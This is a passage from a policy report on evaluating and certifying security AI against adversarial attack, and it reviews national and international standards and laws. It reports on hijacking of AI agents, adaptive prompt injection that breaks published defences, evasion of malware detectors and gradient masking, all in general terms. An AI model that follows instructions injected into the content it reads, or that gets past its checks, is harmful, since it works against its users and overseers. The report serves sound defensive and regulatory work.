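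Measured robustness can depend heavily on which attacks are used in the test. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, describes an experiment with an AI agent that did office tasks using an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack in a public benchmark hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and AISI staff then developed attacks for that model on some of the tasks and tried them on others, where they succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three simulated environments they were not designed for. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers gave attack success rates near zero for the majority. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt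 Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that did well against fixed prompt injections let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

Kaur suggests how a few skilled campaigns could count for more than many stock attacks. Testers would first attack a reference system known to be weak, to show how often their method works. In Kaur's invented example, a team beats 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If one of its campaigns fails against a new product, the odds that the product is strong rise ninefold. If the team also beat 85% of strong systems, five failed campaigns would raise the odds less than eightfold, because failure would be rare against either kind. This would be a sensible way to qualify laboratories, but measuring how often testers beat strong systems requires systems that everyone accepts as strong, and malware detection has few obvious candidates.

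### Proof instead of testing

A mathematical guarantee can cover attacks that nobody has tried, as long as they stay within a defined set of changes. One way to get such a guarantee is with a verifier, a program that works through a model's arithmetic and proves that no permitted change will alter its answer. Verification is practical mainly for small models. Talluri's testing tool supports it only for neural networks with fewer than a million parameters.

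Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size. The system classifies many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and takes the majority answer. A small change to the original shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large enough majority. The guarantee is statistical. Talluri's settings use 100 or 1,000 noisy copies and accept a 1% or 0.1% chance of error.

These guarantees fit security AI poorly. They usually cover changes only up to a certain size, and a malware author can add megabytes of harmless content. In the benchmark of thirty Windows detectors, most of those with guarantees against small alterations still scored poorly. Zaro's proof for two intrusion detectors covered changes to a connection within a chosen range, but an intruder has no reason to stay within it. With prompt injection, it isn't clear what a small change would be, since an attacker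 can reword an instruction completely and keep its meaning. The guarantees also don't show that an answer is right. If a detector misses a malicious file, a proof could show that it will also miss all the slightly altered versions.

The guarantee covers one trained model and no longer holds once the vendor retrains it. The proof software may also be wrong. Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established verifiers. A regulator could reasonably accept a proof as evidence about one part of a product, but would still need people to test the whole product by attacking it.

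### Would a second laboratory get the same answer?

A pass mark shared by thirty countries would be of little use if laboratories could not repeat each other's tests. In 2024, Moulton and colleagues tried to repeat a set of results on formal guarantees published only a year earlier. The software needed a version of Python that current operating systems no longer supplied. The researchers found an old computer with the same model of graphics card the original team had used, but the program still ran out of memory. They eventually got 16 of the original tests to run.

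Their paper is about cybersecurity AI, but the tests they reran used images of handwritten digits. They compare old and new results for five versions of one neural network, and the table's caption describes the figures as accuracy on unaltered images. Three results matched to within a percentage point, one fell from 83.27% to 78%, and another fell from 35.87% to 28%, a relative difference of 22%. All five new figures are whole percentages, as they would be if the rerun had used 100 images. If it did, chance alone could explain a gap of eight points. The results are therefore weak evidence that robustness results drift. The trouble the researchers had running the tests at all is a more convincing warning. Their recommended remedies would suit an international scheme, in which laboratories could package the complete software environment with each result and archive the old versions.

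Fewer things could go wrong in testing if every laboratory ran the same automated tool. Talluri's Auto-ART, released in 2026, combines more than 50 attacks, runs a selection of them against a model, and compares the results with thresholds to produce a pass or fail. For example, attacks that hide instructions in a web page or in documents retrieved by an AI agent must succeed less than 5% of the time. The tool also sorts its results under seven sets of rules and guidance, including the EU's AI Act, so that a company can give them to an auditor.

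The most useful part of Auto-ART for a regulator may be a check for gradient masking that runs before the attacks. Many attacks use a model's gradients, which show how to change an input to move the score most. Gradient masking happens when a defence makes these gradients misleading without making the model harder to fool, so the attacks fail and the model looks robust. The check caught 11 of 12 known cases (92%), but Talluri chose the alarm threshold to reach that rate on those cases, so the figure is a poor guide to how it would do on new ones. A second check ranks models by robustness in about 12 seconds each, compared with 360 for a full set of attacks, and the two rankings mostly agreed.

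Talluri tested these checks on ten classifiers of small images. The paper's abstract gives the gap between their average and worst-case robustness as 23.5 percentage points, but it is 11.2 in the detailed results. The larger figure compares the worst case with the score on the single type of change used in the public ranking. Auto-ART's overall security score still uses the average attack success rate. A regulator who adopted the tool unchanged would also have trouble with malware detectors, because the gradient check is less informative for components without gradients, such as decision trees. The detector that best resisted altered malware in the table of four was built from decision trees.

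### Does certification reduce harm?

Little of this would be worth the expense if certified products or firms suffered as many attacks as uncertified ones. Some evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for ordinary cybersecurity that marked its tenth anniversary in 2024. It doesn't test AI. Organisations must have five technical controls in place. According to the evaluation published by the British technology department, DSIT, the basic level is a verified self-assessment, while at the "Plus" level independent testers check a sample of the organisation's systems. Certificates last one year.

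The scheme has a modest threat model, which the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials brochure* describes as an attack from the internet using publicly known tools. The scheme's designers considered many additional controls but kept to five, because each extra one would have made certification harder and more expensive. A robustness standard could be just as modest and still stop a lot of attackers. However, if skilled hacking models become free to download in 2027, as the Centre expects, "publicly known tools" will include much stronger ones, even though the wording of the threat model stays the same.

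According to the NCSC, organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate are 92% less likely to make a claim on cyber insurance than those without one. The data come from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification. In the anniversary speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK minister presented this as proof that the scheme improves security.

The evidence is weaker than that, because organisations choose whether to apply. The Record reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate, fewer than 1%. Those that apply are probably more careful than the rest and might have made few claims anyway. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) makes a fairer comparison, between certified organisations and others with the same insurance policy, and finds a difference of 80%. This removes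 the effect of different insurance, but not of being careful. Claims also leave out any harm that nobody noticed or reported.

Compulsory certification is less open to this objection. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describe a firm that required its suppliers to be certified and reports about 80% fewer incidents. The suppliers hadn't all volunteered, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the fall came from certification. Woods and Böhme show in *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk* that simple statistical relationships between security and harm can be spurious. Woods and Seymour (2023) found in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* that no authority collects the evidence on security measures and ranks them by how well they work. In the studies they reviewed, the most effective measure was managing which systems are exposed to attack, followed by prompt patching.

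Cyber Essentials may well reduce harm, but the size of the effect is unknown. A government that introduced a certificate for security AI could measure its effect by randomly choosing which departments had to buy certified products first, then comparing their incidents with those of the other departments. This would be easy to arrange at the start but impossible once every department had to comply.

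### Training for the exam

Once a score decides whether a detector can be sold, vendors will train their detectors for the test. Training on known attacks does help a detector resist them, but the score then improves faster than the protection. Kaur regards this as unavoidable when the test set is published. Talluri lists the belief that a fixed set of attacks can represent safety as one of the riskiest assumptions in robustness research, because new attacks routinely get past defenses tested against sets that once seemed sufficient.

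A common test could also give products the same blind spot. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading AI models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. Some attacks worked across many models and situations, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. The competition tested general-purpose agents, but security agents run on similar models. If all vendors trained against one official set of attacks, any attack missing from that set could work against all of them.

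In the competition, attacks that beat the more robust models were likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. This suggests that the organisers of a test should collect attacks that have beaten the most robust products, because a test built from attacks on weak products could let mediocre ones pass.

To counter overtraining, Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep test sets secret and control access to them. But a vendor could learn a little about the hidden set from each result, so the keeper would have to limit how often a vendor can submit. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from looking for faults such as the one that let a crude Android detector do well by reading package names. The keeper would also hold a collection of working attacks on products used worldwide, and some governments would not trust a foreign agency with it.

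Replacing the attacks regularly reduces the damage when a set leaks, and CAISI argues that evaluations have to keep adapting anyway. But a detector that scored 90 last year and 85 this year may have got worse or been given a harder test. Keeping a small group of attacks the same from year to year would help show which, though vendors would eventually train for those as well.

Because detectors get worse as malware changes, a robustness certificate could expire after one year, as Cyber Essentials certificates do. Updates are harder to handle. Jiang and colleagues want developers to disclose what would trigger a new evaluation, such as a change in the data a system receives. Security vendors retrain their detectors often, and if every retraining cancelled the certificate, some would delay improvements and leave customers with a weaker product. A quick automatic test after each update, with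 a full adaptive test every year or after a major change, would be more workable. Auto-ART's complete run on the largest image classifier took less than 15 minutes, so the quick test need not be a burden. Someone other than the vendor would have to decide which changes are major, because the vendor saves money by calling them minor.

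## What do the published standards require?

No published standard sets a score that a malware detector, or any other security AI, must reach when someone tries to deceive it. The nearest thing to a common rule is a European standard from December 2025, which requires organisations that follow it to test their AI systems for security but lets them choose the tests. Other documents describe threats or explain how to plan a test, and several are unfinished. Nearly all of them deal with AI in general rather than AI used for security.

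### From joint guidance to a European standard

National cyber agencies were the first to publish guidance. In November 2023, the UK's NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, published voluntary guidelines for developing all kinds of AI systems securely. They advised developers to release a system only after a security evaluation, such as benchmarking or red-teaming. According to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), 19 international partners endorsed the guidelines.

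ENISA reviewed the existing standards in the same year. It concluded that general standards for information security and quality management could reduce some of the risks of AI if someone wrote guidance on applying them. Both kinds are process standards, so a vendor could be certified under both without anyone examining its malware detector.

The British government then wrote its voluntary code of practice, which it intended from the start as the basis for a standard from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents backed the plan. *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity*, published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, describes a discussion about the code. It mentions that the government added material on decommissioning AI systems after feedback, and stresses aligning the code with the work of NIST and ETSI so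 that organisations don't face several versions of the same advice.

ETSI published the British code's requirements as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted them as a European standard on 8 December, a little over ten months after the code appeared. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, repeats the code's provisions on testing almost word for word, which helps to explain the speed.

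ETSI consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries before the standard was adopted. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) calls it a global standard and encourages countries outside Europe to adopt it. ETSI has also mapped the standard's requirements to security guidelines from Singapore, so that a company following one set can see how much of the other it already meets.

National bodies in Europe had until 30 September 2026 to endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025. The Estonian catalogue entry for the ETSI document lists no EU directive or regulation, whereas an entry for a harmonised standard would.

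### What the 13 principles cover

The 13 principles follow an AI system through five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. ETSI assigns each duty to a role. Developers create or adapt a system, system operators install and run it, and data custodians control the data. For example, the company that trains a malware detector is a developer, and a hospital that installs it is a system operator. Each principle has numbered provisions, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow the standard or whose customers insist on it.

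ETSI requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks and to analyse threats. Its examples of threats are poisoning and two attacks that extract information about the training data. They don't include evasion, the main danger to a malware detector, though it fits ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack. Developers who train on public data must also record where they got it, because poisoning is usually discovered only after training, if at all.

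Developers who let outsiders query a model over the internet have to make it harder to attack that way, for instance by limiting the number of queries. This would do nothing against an attacker who has bought a copy of the detector.

ETSI requires AI systems to withstand attacks but sets no numerical threshold. It acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in these systems whatever controls their makers apply. "Withstand" therefore can't mean stopping every attack, and a vendor and an auditor could easily disagree about how many failures are too many.

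Two of the six provisions on testing are requirements. Developers must test what they release, and operators must test a system before deploying it. Using independent testers and sharing the findings with operators are only recommended.

ETSI's references show that its text has little connection to the research on malware detectors. ETSI lists related documents for each principle, but the list for testing omits both NIST's catalogue of attacks and ELSA, the EU project that ran the Android malware competition. It cites the 2023 edition of the catalogue under threat analysis and ELSA under staff awareness.

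### One clause applied to a malware detector

Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to ensure that every model, application and system they release has been "tested as part of a security assessment process". If the company selling its malware detector in thirty countries wanted to comply, it could consult ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which works through each provision for four imaginary kinds of system. Three are built on language models. The fourth, which detects fraudulent payments, is the closest to a malware detector because it is also a classifier whose input comes partly from criminals.

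Following that example, the company would first write a threat model that includes evasion. Before release, it would test the detector against the evasion attacks in the threat model and check the surrounding software for ordinary flaws. Its regular penetration tests, in which experts try to break in, would also include files designed to get past the detector. The guide mentions free toolkits for generating such attacks.

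Three further steps are recommendations. The company would hire outside testers who understand AI. It would check whether the detector's output helps an attacker work out how it reaches decisions. In the fraud example, the developer replaces exact scores with broad risk levels. A detector could similarly report only "blocked" or "allowed", which would slow an attacker trying to lower a score step by step. The company would also tell its customers what the tests found. The fraud developer reports that its system stops fewer disguised payments when they go to a business the customer has used before. A detector's maker might have to report that the detector misses more altered malware when the attacker pads the file with code from a popular program.

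An auditor could then look at a threat model, a test report and a decision to release. But the company itself would have made all the choices that determine the result:

- which malware to alter, and by which methods
- whether the testers have a copy of the model
- how many attempts they get per file
- how many false alarms the detector may raise during the test
- how many altered files may get through before the company delays the release

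The number of attempts alone can make the same detector look strong or weak, so the maker could run only an easy test and still meet the clause. It could also meet the clause by running a hard test and releasing the product regardless of the result. The maker decides how often to repeat the tests, since the guide defines "regularly" as anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk.

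Another gap is that the tests are tied to the threat model, so a company need not test for an attack it didn't think of. For example, a company that considered only Gmail's scanners as targets would have left out Magika, the model that Google's researchers attacked.

Other provisions partly make up for this. A developer who identifies a threat and can't resolve it has to tell the operators, who have to tell the users. A company that finds that 40% of altered files get through therefore can't comply without disclosing it. But the rule also penalises careful testing, because a company that tests hard will find more weaknesses to disclose, while a competitor with easy tests can truthfully report that it knows of none.

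### Where general rules fit security AI badly

ETSI wrote the standard for AI systems of all kinds, and some of its requirements are awkward for security tools. Developers have to apply "checks and sanitisation" to data and inputs, and ETSI's definition of sanitisation includes removing malicious content. That makes sense for a shop's chatbot, but a malware detector needs malicious files to learn from, and a security assistant has to read attackers' text to report it, which is why filtering lowered accuracy in the SecureCAI tests. An experienced auditor would probably allow an exception, but auditors in thirty countries might allow different ones.

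Operators also have to tell users before they update a model. This is reasonable if a bank changes the model that handles loan applications, but a hospital that followed the rule literally for a malware detector would keep sending its staff notices that few would read.

The hospital would also have to test the detector, with the vendor's support, before deploying it. Few hospitals can alter live malware safely, so most would probably rerun whatever tests the vendor supplied. The guide suggests benchmark suites, which may come from an independent third party. A respected benchmark of altered malware would save hospitals from each having to alter malware themselves, but ETSI doesn't name one.

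The general rules work better for security agents. Anyone who connects an AI system to other systems has to assess the risk and grant only the permissions the job requires. The guide explains that an agent's actions are not fully predictable and that an attacker can coerce it. This fits the NetInjectBench results, in which restricting agents to a fixed list of actions prevented most unsafe choices. National cyber agencies also published joint guidance on agents in 2026.

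### Who would check

ETSI's guide doesn't cover how to verify that a company has met each provision, which is the subject of a companion document on conformity assessment, TS 104 216. The standard cites that document for guidance on evaluating AI systems, but a January 2026 notice from techUK, the British technology trade association, described it as still in development (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*). The notice also said that the UK would soon update its own code to match the European text.

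For now, customers check compliance themselves. Organisations should make sure that their outside providers follow EN 304 223. The AI Standards Hub, a British partnership that helps organisations use and shape standards, expects buyers to refer to the standard in contracts and supplier requirements, and companies to use it when gathering evidence for audits. A ministry could therefore already include it in a tender for malware detectors. The bidders' documents would show that each had a testing process, but the ministry would still have to compare the detectors itself.

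Retraining is a problem for any certificate, and another ETSI document may help. In January, ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, a method for checking conformity automatically and continuously, on the grounds that occasional audits no longer suffice for systems that keep changing. It applies to AI in general and covers quality and transparency as well as security. A continuous audit could confirm that a detector was tested after every update, but it would need a threshold from another source to confirm that the new version was still good enough.

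A published ETSI report covers when to stop testing. KIOS's *Certification and Evaluation*, a list on the website of a research centre at the University of Cyprus, says the report includes "test adequacy criteria" that can serve as a stopping condition. If vendors had to state which criterion they used, customers could at least tell whether testing stopped because the testers had nothing left to try or because the budget ran out.

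### The international documents

ISO and the IEC, whose members are national standards bodies from around the world, publish their AI standards jointly. ISO/IEC 27090 (ISO/IEC, 2026), published on 14 October 2026, covers security threats to AI systems. It is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI, and its stated aim is to inform them about the consequences of these threats and ways to detect and mitigate them. Because the standard is meant to inform, a detector can't pass or fail it, but the document may help a vendor write a better threat model.

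ISO's 27090 project started in 2022. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post, criticizes ISO's slowness and attributes it to the difficulty of getting everyone involved to agree on something useful. Four years for an informative document is discouraging for anyone who hopes to agree on a pass mark the same way. ETSI was much faster, but it started from a text that the British government had already drafted and consulted on.

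The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals directly with robustness, but only for neural networks. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on standards and quality, listed two parts in 2024. The first, from 2021, is an overview that the European standards bodies have also adopted. The second, from 2023, sets out how to use formal methods, meaning mathematical proof.

A standards series on neural networks is not well suited to malware detectors. It excludes EmberGBDT, a decision-tree model that held up well against altered files, but includes ResNet18, which altered files almost always evaded.

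A shared method is most likely to come from the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2025) applies established software-testing standards to AI systems. Testers start with a system's risks and choose suitable techniques for each, so two makers of detectors could both list evasion as a risk but test for it differently. Part 3 covers verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation. ISO/IEC (2026) sold a final draft during the year and by June listed the finished text as under publication.

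Part 7, the part closest to adversarial testing, is still at an early stage. It will give guidance on red-teaming, including how to choose attack methods and how to plan and carry out an assessment. ISO/IEC registered the project in April 2025, and in August 2026 *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, the entry from the German standards institute DIN, still listed it as an approved work item. The planned guidance is "technology-agnostic", so it has to suit both chatbots and malware detectors, and probably won't specify how many bytes of a file a tester may change. Two laboratories that followed it would describe their tests in similar terms, which would help a buyer see why their figures differed.

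The registered ISO/IEC project for Part 8 builds on the unfinished Part 7. Part 8 will cover systems that take text and produce text, which would include a security assistant that summarises alerts. If an agent also acts on what it reads, for example by disconnecting a machine, the harm comes from the action, and a test of the text alone could miss it.

### The European drafts for the AI Act

At the European Commission's request, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting standards to support the EU's AI Act. Their joint committee's drafts include standards on cybersecurity and on robustness, where a European test method is most likely to appear. The committee is behind schedule even on less technical subjects. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), a presentation by the British standards body, reported in July that a companion standard on quality management was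 still unpublished.

That companion standard is for providers of high-risk AI systems and is structured around an article of the Act. BSI argues that existing general standards don't match the Act's requirements, so a company can't simply reuse the certificates it has. The same may prove true of EN 304 223. ETSI presents it as a way to support the Act's cybersecurity provisions and says experts from the joint committee helped with it, but ETSI wrote it before the committee had finished its own text on the subject. A detector manufacturer that complied with the ETSI standard in 2026 might have to redo part of the work.

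### NIST's vocabulary and its unfinished profile

NIST's catalogue of adversarial attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, is the most useful of these documents for describing a test because it gives testers in different countries the same names for attacks and for the attacker's knowledge and goals. If two laboratories both reported that their attacker could query the detector but had no copy of it, a regulator would know that the attackers had the same kind of access, but would still have to ask how many queries each laboratory allowed.

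The Cyber AI Profile, the NIST draft with the labels Secure, Defend and Thwart, is the only document in the group with a part about using AI for defence. Megas and colleagues organise it around the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used guide to managing cyber risk. The draft is meant to help organisations manage the risks of AI systems and identify opportunities to use AI for security.

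ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework* (2025), from a news site for people with US security clearances, reported that more than 6,500 people belonged to the group that contributed to the draft. Megas and colleagues invited comments until 30 January 2026, and NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in the spring, reported that more than 1,400 had been received.

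NIST had planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026, with links to additional resources. In June, the project's web page, by then titled *Cyber SI Profile* with "SI" in place of "AI", still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". ETSI has already mapped its requirements to the profile and may have to redo the mapping when the text changes.

### Is there a common score anywhere?

The table covers the documents above and the 2023 joint guidelines. "Nobody" means no outside body checks compliance unless a customer or regulator decides to.

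| Document | Status | Adversarial testing | Method or score | Who checks | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC and CISA guidelines | Published November 2023 | Advises security evaluation before release | Neither | Nobody | AI in general |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published December 2025 | Requires security tests before release and deployment | Neither | Customers and auditors; assessment guide in development in January 2026 | AI in general |
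| ISO/IEC 24029 | Parts 1 and 2 published 2021 and 2023 | Assesses the robustness of neural networks | Formal methods in Part 2; no score | Nobody | Neural networks in general |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published October 2026 | Information on detecting and mitigating threats | Neither in its stated scope | Nobody | AI in general |
| ISO/IEC 42119 | Part 2 published 2025; Part 3 under publication in June 2026; Parts 7 and 8 at an early stage | General testing now; red-teaming later | General process; no score in its stated scope | Nobody | AI in general |
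| CEN-CENELEC drafts on cybersecurity and robustness | In preparation | To be settled | To be settled | Depends on the AI Act | AI covered by the Act |
| NIST catalogue of attacks | Published 2025 | Names and classifies attacks and defences | Neither | Nobody | AI in general, with some security examples |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft December 2025; comments under review in June 2026 | Part of managing the risks of AI systems | Neither | Nobody | AI in general and security AI |

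A common robustness score for security AI would need an agreed set of files or other inputs, a threat model, a rule for counting successful attacks, and a pass mark. No published document in the table has all four, though the CEN-CENELEC drafts could still change this for products covered by the Act. Some parts exist in separate documents. The NIST catalogue has the vocabulary for a threat model, and the ETSI standard requires testing.

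Researchers have come closer than the standards bodies. ELSA's competition for Android malware detectors had everything on this list except a minimum level of robustness. Talluri's Auto-ART does have pass marks, but it is one researcher's tool. A standards body that wanted a score for malware detectors could begin with the competition's rules. It would then have to decide how much altered malware a detector may miss, and accept that this limit would keep some existing products off the market.

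## How do national and regional rules differ?

Suppose the company with the malware detector also sells an AI detector of network intrusions to hospitals, factories and power companies in the European Union, the United States, China, Britain, Singapore and South Korea. The published standards bind the company only where a law or contract makes them binding, so what it must do before each sale depends on local rules. China requires outsiders to assess the detector, and the EU will from December 2027. Both requirements apply because the product detects intrusions, and the newer AI rules in both places mostly don't cover it.

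### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for as long as they are in use. The paragraph on robustness in the European Commission's official online text, *Article 15*, covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, which developers can guard against with measures such as backups.

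Deliberate attacks fall under cybersecurity. High-risk systems must resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how the system is used, what it produces or how well it works. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned ready-made components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Prompt injection isn't on the list, though it can change what a system produces.

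Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum scores for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. Under Article 13, developers must state in the instructions for use the levels against which they tested the system. Because the Act prescribes no common test, two developers could state levels that a buyer can't compare. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as metrology (measurement) institutes. That work could lead to a common robustness test, but the article gives no deadline.

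Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and many security agents, to carry out and document adversarial testing. If the intrusion detector uses such a model to explain its alarms, those tests offer some reassurance, but they don't cover how the vendor feeds a customer's logs into the model, where an attacker could place a prompt injection. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2024) finds shortcomings in both articles and aims to bring the Act's legal terms closer to those of machine-learning research. The Act's separate treatment of robustness and attacks is an example of the gap between the two.

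Article 15 does not apply yet because the EU adopted an amendment in July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the high-risk duties. According to The National Law Review, stand-alone systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as credit assessment and critical infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. AI built into products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

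Systems on the list that are in use before the 2027 date can avoid the duties unless their design changes significantly, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. However, those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late standards as one reason for the change, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. Lawmakers had written duties that companies could not easily meet until committees had worked out the details. Any law that depended on an international standard for security AI would be delayed in the same way, probably for longer, because more countries would have to agree on the text.

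### Is an intrusion detector high-risk?

In most cases, Article 15 does not cover intrusion detectors, even though they face the attacks it names.

A detector is most likely to become high-risk through the category for critical infrastructure, which includes electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic and important digital services. This category covers only "safety components", and Recital 55 of the Act, quoted on ai-act-law.eu, excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. Recitals explain a law and are not enforceable themselves, but the Commission has adopted the same view. Its page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, describes an AI system that monitors an energy grid's network traffic and alerts staff to possible intrusions or malware, and which is not high-risk.

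A similar-sounding example on the page is high-risk. That system looks for anomalies in a grid's operating data to support decisions about critical functions such as load distribution and shutdowns. A power company could run both systems in the same control room, but only the second would have to resist evasion under Article 15.

The exclusion may also not cover products that do both jobs. The Commission's intrusion monitor works independently of the systems that control the physical grid. If the company's detector could disconnect equipment on its own, a regulator might doubt that its purpose was solely cybersecurity. McCann FitzGerald notes that this category applies only when the organisation using the system has been designated a critical entity under a separate EU law. Organisations don't have to tell suppliers about their designation, so the company might learn of it only from a requirement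 in a tender.

A detector can also become high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a factory machine. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count cybersecurity components as safety components if their failure could endanger people or property. A footnote limits Recital 55's exclusion to critical infrastructure. If the company built its detector into a factory robot, and a missed intrusion would let someone take control of the arm and injure a worker, the detector would probably be a safety component. It would then be high-risk if machinery law required an outside assessment of the robot.

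Under the draft, failure includes false negatives, so missing a disguised attack would count. The danger must be real, not just theoretical, and purely financial loss or damage to a company's reputation is not enough. Most intrusion detectors protect data, money and the ability to keep working, so they fall outside this category unless their failure could cause physical harm.

The Commission seems to have taken a broader view earlier. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a preliminary document about wireless devices, seen by the news outlet Euractiv, that classified AI components protecting such devices from attack as high-risk even if the maker was allowed to self-assess the device. Lawmakers later feared that the old definition of a "safety function" covered too much. The 2026 amendment therefore tied the term to preventing or reducing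 risks to the health and safety of people or property, which makes the broader view harder to defend.

The classification could still change because the guidelines were a draft in May 2026 and are not binding, as the Commission acknowledges in their general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

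### The European law that does apply

The company should worry more about the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law of October 2024 on the security of hardware and software. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, lists intrusion detection systems among the "important" products in class II, whose makers can't simply declare their own compliance. From 11 December 2027, a notified body (an assessor authorised by an EU country) must examine the product or the maker's quality system. A sufficiently demanding European cybersecurity certificate, if available, can replace that examination.

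Springlex's *Annex I Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025), a copy of the technical descriptions, defines an intrusion detection system by what it does. The definition covers products that monitor traffic inside a network and identify attempted, current or past intrusions, whether or not they use AI. Other security AI falls into different classes:

| Security AI | Class | Outside assessment |
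|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion detector | II | Required |
| Phishing filter sold as an anti-spam gateway | II | Required |
| Malware detector | I | Required unless the maker fully applies a recognised standard or certification scheme |
| System that collects and correlates security data | I | Required unless the maker fully applies a recognised standard or certification scheme |

Open-source products in either class can avoid the outside assessment if their makers publish the technical documentation. Otherwise, class I products can avoid it only if the standards are ready in time. If the standards are late, makers of malware detectors will compete with makers of intrusion detectors for the same assessors.

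None of the law's essential requirements mentions evasion, poisoning or any other attack specific to AI. Products must have secure default settings, control access, protect data from manipulation and receive security updates. Makers must assess the risks, test security regularly and include test reports in their documentation. A careful assessor could use these requirements to ask for evidence of how a detector handles altered traffic, but another might approve the same detector after checking only its login page and update process.

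The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires products to go on sale without "known exploitable vulnerabilities", which could, if read strictly, keep every AI detector off the market. Vendors of ordinary software can fix known bugs before release, but researchers can find altered inputs that fool almost any classifier. If each of these inputs counted as a vulnerability, no vendor that had tested thoroughly could sell its detector, but if none counted, a vendor could sell one that it knew to be easily fooled. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, which has applied since September 2026, raises the same difficulty, because it is unclear whether an intruder who evades a detector by disguising traffic has exploited a vulnerability.

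Retraining also causes trouble here. If a notified body approves one version of a product, the maker must tell it about any later change that may affect compliance, and such changes need further approval. A vendor that retrains weekly would probably prefer to have its quality system assessed instead, in which case the notified body approves and monitors how the company designs and tests its products. That is more practical, but the assessment then depends more on the vendor's procedures than on any one version of the detector.

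The reporting duty also covers products already on the market in December 2027, but the law's other requirements apply to them only if their makers substantially modify them. The Commission has to publish guidance on what counts as a substantial modification. If retraining on new traffic doesn't count, an old detector could remain exempt from those requirements for years while its model changed completely.

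Notified bodies may release the contents of their evaluation reports only if the manufacturer agrees, although public authorities can request the test results. A hospital choosing between two approved detectors may therefore know only that both passed.

### The United States tests models for hacking

US federal policy in 2026 focused on AI's offensive capabilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a framework to test whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had finished the framework by its deadline and was discussing the next steps. The tests are voluntary for developers and take place before models are widely released.

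CAISI, the NIST unit that ran the experiment described earlier on hijacking office agents, already had testing agreements with developers. In May it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). The agreements let government evaluators, joined by experts from other agencies, test models before and after release, including in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

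Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what a model can do. A test of the intrusion detector would need to leave every defence on, because a buyer wants to know whether attackers can get past the finished product. Even if the detector runs on a model that CAISI has tested, a low score for hacking ability would not show that the model can recognise a disguised intrusion or ignore an instruction hidden in a log.

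Neither the voluntary tests nor the CAISI agreements require the company to do anything before it sells the detector. Federal agencies and other customers can set conditions in their contracts, and NIST's Cyber AI Profile may influence those conditions once it is finished. CAISI has started an initiative on standards for AI agents and asked for comments on draft practices for automated benchmark tests. This work could eventually help buyers of security agents, although CAISI did not design it specifically for them.

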